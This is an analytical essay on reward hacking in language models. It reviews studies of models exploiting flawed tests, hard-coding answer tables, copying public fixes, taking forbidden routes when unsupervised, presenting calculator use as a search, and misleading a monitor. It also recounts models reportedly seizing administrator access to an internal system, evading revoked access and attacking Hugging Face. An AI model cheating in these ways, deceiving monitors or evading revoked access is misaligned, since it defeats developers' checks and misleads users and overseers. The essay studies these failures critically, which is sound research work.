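Misunderstanding the problems does not explain why the 14-billion-parameter model cheated. The researchers examined the model's reasoning about a fixed set of cheating answers at several points in training. At step 40, the model treated 82 percent of them as correct. By step 200, it treated only 14 percent as correct and identified 74 percent as wrong, but it was producing such answers far more often. A model can thus represent the objective well enough to recognize wrong answers and still learn to produce them because they earn reward.

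In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles, for language models. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which is used in training, and some also have a different hidden reward, which measures what the designers want. They used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before this training, all four scored near the minimum and did not show the later gap between the two rewards, so the training produced the gap.

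In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao say the gap narrowed at the larger size, but it is about 15 points for both models in these rounded figures. The larger model presumably got better at reaching the goal but still took the forbidden route about as often when no supervisor was present. Its training had not finished, so the gap might have changed later.

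Another puzzle is a grid version of the boat race, in which the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both learned to step back and forth over one arrow. They earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward of nearly zero, because they never completed a lap.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. A competent model finds the back-and-forth trick immediately, and training reinforces it before the model ever tries a lap. But their results suggest a simpler reason, that laps earned hardly more observed reward than stepping back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that they tested without training it on the puzzle, completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48 but an observed reward of only 24. Training would therefore have done little to favor laps even if the smaller models had tried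 one.

The larger model's success is weak support for the objection about capacity, because what the models had learned earlier mattered more here than their size. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which is the same size but was trained differently, earned a hidden reward of −9. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its reward rose only to 22.

Size may have helped in a third puzzle, where the agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Smaller models headed for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal because both end the episode. The agent loses a point for each step, so ending the episode quickly in the water scored better than wandering. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one run, but did not do so reliably in others. This puzzle is the study's best evidence that some proxies come from a small model's confusion.

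Training can also greatly change how often models of the same size exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture, pretraining and a size of 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which had mostly supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, exploited shortcuts in 0.6 percent of tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. Size cannot explain this difference, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two training procedures also differ in other ways.

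### Varied data with a hidden regularity

The objection about uniform data is correct for CoinRun, but language models also learn misleading cues from training tasks, even after pretraining on a great variety of text. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games" that its researchers presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In one, harmful and harmless prompts came in different writing styles. The models learned to rely on style instead of judging whether a request was harmful, so they behaved safely on prompts that resembled a safety test and unsafely on others.

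The exploits often carried over to new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the outputs of one that had learned to cheat, the second model also cheated more. This is evidence that a learned exploit can spread through SFT data, as OpenAI thinks the goblins may have done. IBM Research gives no figures, so its account doesn't show how strong these effects are. Its researchers also planted the loopholes, so the results don't show how often the effects would arise by accident.

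IBM Research also says that its findings apply even when the reward is correct. That could be true of the game with writing styles, but not of the game in which models reported whether their own answers were right. Audits were rare in that game, so the reward favoured false claims of success, and the models learned to claim success regardless of the truth. That reward was misspecified, and more varied questions would not have corrected it.

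Real tasks can also share an important feature. The bugs in SWE-bench and similar coding benchmarks come from many projects, but they all have public fixes, like those that the Qwen Team's agent learned to look up. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 report by Jain from the coding company Cursor, describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The bug did not appear because the installed copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and looked for the solution.

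Tasks built from old bugs with public fixes are much more varied than the CoinRun levels, but none of them rewards fixing a bug more than looking up the fix. Training on more of these bugs would therefore not prevent this proxy, however varied they were, but including bugs without a public fix could.

### Do better rewards remove the problem?

Beigi and colleagues trained a model with flawed tests as the reward, then switched to complete tests at about step 180, when roughly 40 percent of the model's answers were hacks. The hack rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. This supports the objection that crude rewards are to blame.

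However, the model retained some of what it had learned from the flawed reward. After 80 steps with the complete tests, the researchers restored the flawed ones. Hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164. The model may have been faster partly because it was better at programming, but it could also still recognize and explain the exploits when asked, about as well as before the correction.

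This experiment tests persistence more directly than the GPT-4o or goblin case does. It was also a demanding test, because the complete tests actively penalized cheating, whereas other rewards may have neither encouraged nor penalized creature metaphors after OpenAI stopped rewarding them. But the experiment used deliberately planted flaws, and mainly the ability to cheat persisted. There was very little cheating while the correct reward was in use.

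Closing obvious loopholes also greatly reduces cheating by models that have finished training. Thaman gave models tasks such as searching logs and preparing data, in a workspace that contained files useful for cheating. The honest method took about eight steps in one task, but in one run OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two steps. When Thaman restricted access to such files, added checks on intermediate steps and made other improvements, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate barely changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

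Such fixes become harder as tasks grow. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents build 30 programs, ranging from one that reads a simple data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features in ways the written instructions required, and measured

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

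Zhao and colleagues found that the threshold for the worst tenth of runs, ranked by the size of the gap, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference program, although length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. They suggest that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of visible tests. A crude reward is therefore also a problem in large tasks, because the same number of tests covers less of what matters in a large program.

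Adding tests that combined features narrowed the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database, but widened it by 25 points for a C compiler and hardly changed it on several other tasks. The added tests helped where the agent could write the required code but had lacked feedback, and made little difference where the code was too difficult for it to write.

### Counting instead of collecting examples

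Thaman tested 13 models, including those that rarely or never cheated, so the results aren't limited to striking failures. Each task had a standard and a hard version, with the same opportunities to cheat in both. Successful honest attempts took a median of 12 steps on the standard version and 23 on the hard version.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
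| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The low rates partly support critics of anecdotes. Someone who read only about o3 copying the answer file would get a false impression of Claude Opus 4.5, and even of o3, which did nothing like that in most tests. But exploitation was far from negligible in the models trained most heavily with reinforcement learning, and the rate was higher on the hard version for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually, so the evidence is the consistency of the increase across models.

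The exact percentages call for some caution. Thaman describes ten instances of each task family, with six steps each, so a single exploit would make up 1.7 percent of a model's results for that family. Yet some rates are as low as 0.3 percent, so they must involve weighting or additional runs. This discrepancy has little effect on the large differences between models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

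Counting exploits on a benchmark avoids one kind of selection but introduces another, because researchers choose tasks where cheating is possible. The resulting exploit rate estimates how often a model cheats when it can. To estimate how often people encounter cheating in ordinary use, researchers would also need to know how often ordinary tasks make cheating possible.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

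Three studies that compare models by capability reach conflicting conclusions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. It told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

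Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests. Cursor found in its audit that newer Claude models relied more on looking up known fixes, but GPT models did not show the same increase. The disagreement is less surprising because the two studies measure different things.

| Measure | What can raise it | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
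| Passing contradictory tests | Willingness to cheat and skill at doing so | Generally higher |
| Visible score minus hidden score | Cheating and honest programming mistakes | Lower |
| Loss of score after blocking known fixes | Copying fixes that the model could not write itself | Higher for newer Claude models, without the same rise for GPT |

Zhong and colleagues count only successful attempts to cheat. Suppose a strong model tries to cheat on 60 percent of tasks and succeeds in 90 percent of those attempts, while a weaker model tries on 80 percent of tasks and succeeds in only half of its attempts. The models' measured cheating rates would be 54 and 40 percent, so the strong model would appear to cheat more even though it tries less often.

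This may also explain why Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that had been easier before the change, whereas Thaman found more on harder ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, a model usually has to pass other tests besides the contradictory one, and if it fails any of them, it isn't counted as cheating. Honest success is also impossible at every level of difficulty. Thaman's harder versions make honest success take more work but leave the shortcut as easy as before, and an exploit can show up in the logs even if the final answer is wrong.

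In *SpecBench*, a program can have a large gap without any attempt to cheat. In one database, each feature worked separately, but the features did not share the information they needed to work together. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits rare overall. A stronger model can have a smaller gap because it makes fewer programming mistakes, so this result does not contradict a higher rate of deliberate cheating by stronger models.

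Cursor measured copying in two ways. First, it used another model to inspect 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The inspecting model classified 63 percent of the successful solutions as having come from looking up the fix. Second, Cursor reran the benchmark without access to the project's history and with restricted internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

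If the audited attempts produced the original score of 87%, copied solutions contributed about 55 percentage points of it. Blocking the sources lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have fixed most of the bugs whose fixes it copied without copying. The drop in score measures how much a model needed the copied fixes, not how often it copied. The small drops for GPT models could mean that they copied little or that they copied fixes they could have written themselves.

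In Cursor's results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the losses also did not closely follow capability. At maximum effort, the loss was 0.3 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 9.1 for the newer Opus 4.8. But across Opus 4.8's five effort settings, from lowest to highest, the loss fell from 5.2 points to 4.0 and 3.8, then rose to 8.2 and 9.1. GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than the older GPT-5.4.

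Cursor also sells a coding model, Composer 2.5, so it has a commercial interest in comparisons between models. But its report includes a result unfavorable to Composer, which lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro under the stricter conditions, more than any other model in the study. Jain warns readers not to rely on Composer's original score.

Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. On one set of contradictory tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent by telling it to stop and report flawed tests instead of working around them. By contrast, Rogero cites a METR evaluation in which adding "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate at 80 percent. The first instruction gave the model something else to do when it could not succeed honestly, which may be why it worked better. A ranking of models under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

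### Frequency and sophistication

Rogero considers the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, but clearer that they use more sophisticated methods. A model can cheat less often but in more sophisticated ways, or the reverse.

In one part of *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50 percent of the time and GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 also used subtler methods. It wrote functions that returned different answers to the same input depending on how many times a test had called them, and it redefined equality so that a value could match two contradictory answers. Making the tests read-only prevents edits but not these other methods.

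If more capable models hide their cheating better, studies that rely on monitors will also underestimate how often those models cheat. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to identify known cases of cheating from the record of an agent's work. The Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on short programming problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on tasks that involved larger projects. Opus 4.1 deceived one monitor by presenting an incorrect change as necessary for compatibility with older software. The pass rate in *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem because a model can pass only by cheating, but ordinary tasks do not offer such a clear test.

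Rare exploits can still matter if a developer keeps the highest-scoring result. In one *SpecBench* run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex first wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. A later version used another compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts selected the table because it had the higher visible score, so one exploit was enough to replace the working compiler without any further training of the model.

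## What confirmation by a frontier laboratory changes

The LessWrong post that linked the goblins to paperclips argued that OpenAI's explanation mattered because a frontier laboratory (a developer of the most capable models) had confirmed proxy learning with data from its own product. For years, the evidence had come mostly from theory and toy environments. The post acknowledged that people who already took such failures seriously would learn little from the explanation, but argued that it made the problem much clearer to everyone else.

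The author also inferred that subtler habits are probably much more common than the ones people notice, and that the goblins are relevant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about a machine that turns the world into paperclips.

### Earlier disclosures

OpenAI had made a similar disclosure before this explanation. Rogero quotes a March 2025 paper in which OpenAI researchers published the written reasoning of models that were planning to cheat on coding tests during training. One model proposed making a verification function always return true.

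| Date | Developer | What it reported | What this added |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Models in training planned to cheat on tests | A record of the models' reasoning |
| April–May 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4o had begun to flatter users | A reward as the likely cause of a habit in a released model |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | A model that learned to cheat in production environments also misbehaved elsewhere | Measured transfer, though researchers had told the model about the flaws |
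| February 2026 | Alibaba | A coding agent looked up published fixes | A loophole that nobody had planted |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decoded the answers | Two successes and 16 failed attempts, outside training |
| **April 2026** | **OpenAI** | **A reward for one personality favoured creature metaphors** | **A named reward, a measured preference and measured transfer** |
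| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search | The rate of an inconspicuous habit in real conversations |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo Research | An o3 model became more responsive to its grader during training | Evidence of a general tendency |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Models had exploited an internal software system for over two months | Training had continued after OpenAI revoked the models' access |

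OpenAI had already written about the calculator habit before June, so that row gives the date of its measurements.

Five of these disclosures came before the post about goblins, so its description of the earlier evidence was out of date. But none of the five named a reward and also measured both what it favoured and whether the habit spread. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o only named the reward. Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy measured what Claude 2's reward model preferred, but did not test whether a habit spread to prompts the reward model never scored. Meta's experiment with hearts gives better evidence that a reward caused a habit, but it also had no unrewarded condition.

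The goblins therefore add most to the evidence for transfer and less to the evidence for persistence.

### How far a reader should move

The same evidence can change one reader's opinion a lot and another's hardly at all. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio for OpenAI's account is 10. A reader who gave the claim a 50 percent chance had odds of 1 to 1, which become 10 to 1, or 91 percent. A reader who gave it 95 percent had odds of 19 to 1, which become 190 to 1, or 99.5 percent. The first reader's confidence rises by 41 percentage points and the second's by 4.5, although both treat the evidence as equally strong.

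The ratio should reflect only evidence that is new to the reader. One commenter on another LessWrong post, *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, wrote that the biggest update came from seeing o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 exploit rewards so heavily at the same time. Both models came out about a year before OpenAI explained the goblins. For a reader who had already taken the models' behavior into account, the ratio should be closer to 1.

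How much the confirmation changes also depends on the exact claim. One sound case is enough to show that a rewarded habit has spread to unrewarded conditions in at least one production model, so the only doubt is whether OpenAI got the facts right. A single case is much weaker evidence that this happens often, particularly when the developer chose which case to publish.

### When the laboratory chooses the case

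Suppose there are two possibilities. Either 10 percent of the habits that a developer rewards spread to other conditions, or only 1 percent do. If an outsider picks one habit at random and finds that it spread, the likelihood ratio is 10. Now suppose instead that a laboratory checks 100 habits and publishes one that spread, if it finds any. Treating the habits as independent, the chance that it has something to publish is

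1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997 percent if spreading is common

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent if spreading is rare

The ratio is now only about 1.6, because the laboratory would probably have a case to publish either way.

| Opinion before | After a randomly chosen case | After a case the laboratory chose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 15% |
| 50% | 91% | 61% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 97% |

OpenAI could restore the lost information by reporting how many habits it checked and how many spread. Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI doesn't say how many other tics it found. OpenAI names several animals, but the same training could also have changed sentence structure or the style of jokes.

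OpenAI could also be wrong about what caused the habit. Suppose investigators blame a reward in one of every five cases where it did not cause the habit. Their finding can then multiply the odds that the reward was the cause by at most 5. Outsiders cannot estimate the actual error rate because OpenAI published neither data nor code for repeating its audit.

The evidence for the habit is stronger than the evidence for its cause, since Arena saw creature words increase in its own traffic. OpenAI had limited choice about discussing the goblins once the press had reported the instruction in Codex, although it could still choose which measurements to publish. The admission was mildly embarrassing, which is some reason to believe it. But a story about goblins does a company little harm, and OpenAI's version ends with the new auditing tools that came out of the investigation.

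A developer can limit its own room for selective reporting by committing to a prediction first. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an attempt at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the replacements to forecast the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they committed to forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production measurements, though they had updated their method after the model's release.

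They had registered the hypothesis that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The paper reports that, overall, the results did not support this hypothesis. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a web page about the same work, makes that comparison only for categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the forecasts did better. A developer cannot know before release which categories those will be. Someone who read only the web page would get too favourable an impression of the method, even though every number on the page may be correct.

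### Habits that are harder to notice

A small change in how often a model uses a tool, how confident it sounds or how it interprets an ambiguous request is much harder to find than the word "goblin", which anyone can search for. The LessWrong post concludes that such leakage is probably much more common than memorable episodes are.

The true number of cases is at least the number people have found, but claiming it is "much higher" requires an estimate of how many they miss. If a laboratory finds half of its models' verbal tics but only one in 20 of their subtler habits, one known case of each would suggest about two tics and 20 subtler habits. Neither OpenAI's account nor the post gives such detection rates.

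In the calculator habit, GPT-5.1 did arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. A user who read only the answer would probably not have noticed. No other kind of misaligned behaviour reached as high a rate in OpenAI's measurements across the GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls it reward hacking, but neither the paper nor the web page identifies a reward that favoured it, so it may not be a habit that spread from one condition to another.

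It was also the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. This is some evidence that there isn't much hidden serious misbehaviour, at least among behaviours common enough to detect. For GPT-5.4, the detection threshold was about 3 cases in 100,000.

But OpenAI's account of this search doesn't mention the goblin metaphors, which were becoming more common during the same months. The search was for misalignment, such as deceiving users about tools. A habit of using creature metaphors presumably didn't qualify, and a leaked preference for certain formatting or a certain tone wouldn't have either. The search therefore provides little evidence about how common such habits are.

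A known behavior can still be hard to measure. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real product.

Some preferences may be hard to find even with access to the reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model using a judge model's scores as the reward, and the Llama model acquired a trait from the judge. The part of the reward that differed between judges carried the trait, although it made up only a few percent of the reward's variance. The transfer disappeared in both settings where the researchers removed that part and kept the rest. In one case, the transfer also depended on the exact wording of the sentence that expressed the preference. These results make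 hidden transfer plausible, but they cannot show how often ordinary rewards contain such preferences, because the researchers supplied the preferences themselves.

Outsiders can at least estimate how often a habit occurs once they suspect it. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. On average, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's private data. The same approach could work for other companies' models, but it would not reveal which reward produced a habit.

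### Gans's answer to the paperclip argument

In Bostrom's thought experiment, someone gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making paperclips. The AI finds ways to make them out of almost anything and takes resources from every other activity. It also resists attempts to switch it off, since that would stop it from making more. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this outcome is less likely than it sounds, because the AI would be afraid of what it would have to create.

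Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Humans have strengths s between 0 and 1, and f(s) gives the resources of those with strength s. The AI starts with no strength, and reaching strength y costs it c(y). It chooses y to maximize the resources left over for paperclips:

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

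The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next person has more resources than the AI must use to gain the extra strength needed to take them, or f(y) > c′(y). Suppose everyone has equal resources, so that f(s) = 1. If c(y) = y²/4, c′(y) never rises above one half and the AI takes everything. If c(y) = y², c′(y) reaches 1 at y = ½, and the AI stops halfway.

So far, this supports Bostrom. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power. The paperclip maker would then have the same problem as a human who switches on a superintelligence. The specialist would be stronger and would want resources for its own purpose, so it would take the paperclip maker's resources and no paperclips would be made. The paperclip maker can make some paperclips without the specialist,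 so it leaves the specialist off. It can still switch on AIs that research better production methods, because they have no power to take anything from it. It gets further resources only through voluntary trade.

Gans acknowledges in *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018) that Bostrom's outcome could return if an AI can gain power without rewriting itself, or can solve the control problem with complete confidence. He considers the greater risk to be a human deliberately creating an AI whose goal is power. In Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), he says the paperclip maker would have to be 100 percent certain of staying in control before it took the risk.

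That requirement is too strict. In a LessWrong discussion of the column, *AI and the paperclip problem*, one reader objected that an AI that values every paperclip equally would gamble. If it could either safely make a million paperclips or risk them all for a small chance of making 10²⁰, the gamble would yield more paperclips on average as long as the chance of success was better than one in 100 trillion. Gans avoids this objection in his proof by assuming that the specialist always keeps everything.

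The same reader thought an AI could copy its own goal into a successor more easily than people can turn their values into code. Another reader replied that an AI could have a goal somewhere in its code without having it in a separate, reusable piece. Gans leaves open whether an AI that rewrites itself could commit its later versions to its original goal, and his conclusion depends on the answer.

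### Why a verbal tic is not a goal

The LessWrong post accepts Gans's argument as reasonable for an AI that improves itself. It replies that the goblins spread through rewards, shared weights and reused outputs alone, without any AI making a strategic decision.

This is a fair description of the goblins, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a learned proxy or a habit carried into the wrong setting. His paperclip maker pursues the goal that someone gave it, and it is dangerous because it can plan and overpower people. The post claims that Bostrom's premises were never really about intelligence, yet in Gans's model the AI can take everything only if it becomes stronger than every human, a condition that a model overusing a word doesn't meet.

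The goblins are more relevant to an earlier step, whether developers can control what a model learns to pursue. Training gave ChatGPT a habit that nobody at OpenAI wanted, and it could conceivably produce an unwanted goal in a similar way, as it did with the coin agent. But the goblins are not an example of such a goal under the definition from Langosco and colleagues, which requires a goal to explain the behaviour better than a fixed rule does. A model with the goal of mentioning goblins would look for other ways to do so when the usual one was blocked. OpenAI reports no such behaviour, and a simple tendency to use creature metaphors in playful explanations accounts for everything it does report.

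*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for coding, between learning a narrow trick and having a goal. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may have learned a narrow trick without ever considering what its grader rewards. The paper's o3 results are closer to evidence of a goal, because the model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. The paper also describes a case in which a user asked a model late in training for a random odd number. The prompt contained a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

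The events of summer 2026 bear more directly on Bostrom's concern about AI systems acquiring power. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models first used an internal software system to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control of it. After OpenAI revoked that access, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and then attacked Hugging Face. These agents worked around obstacles, and the evidence about goblins includes no such behavior.
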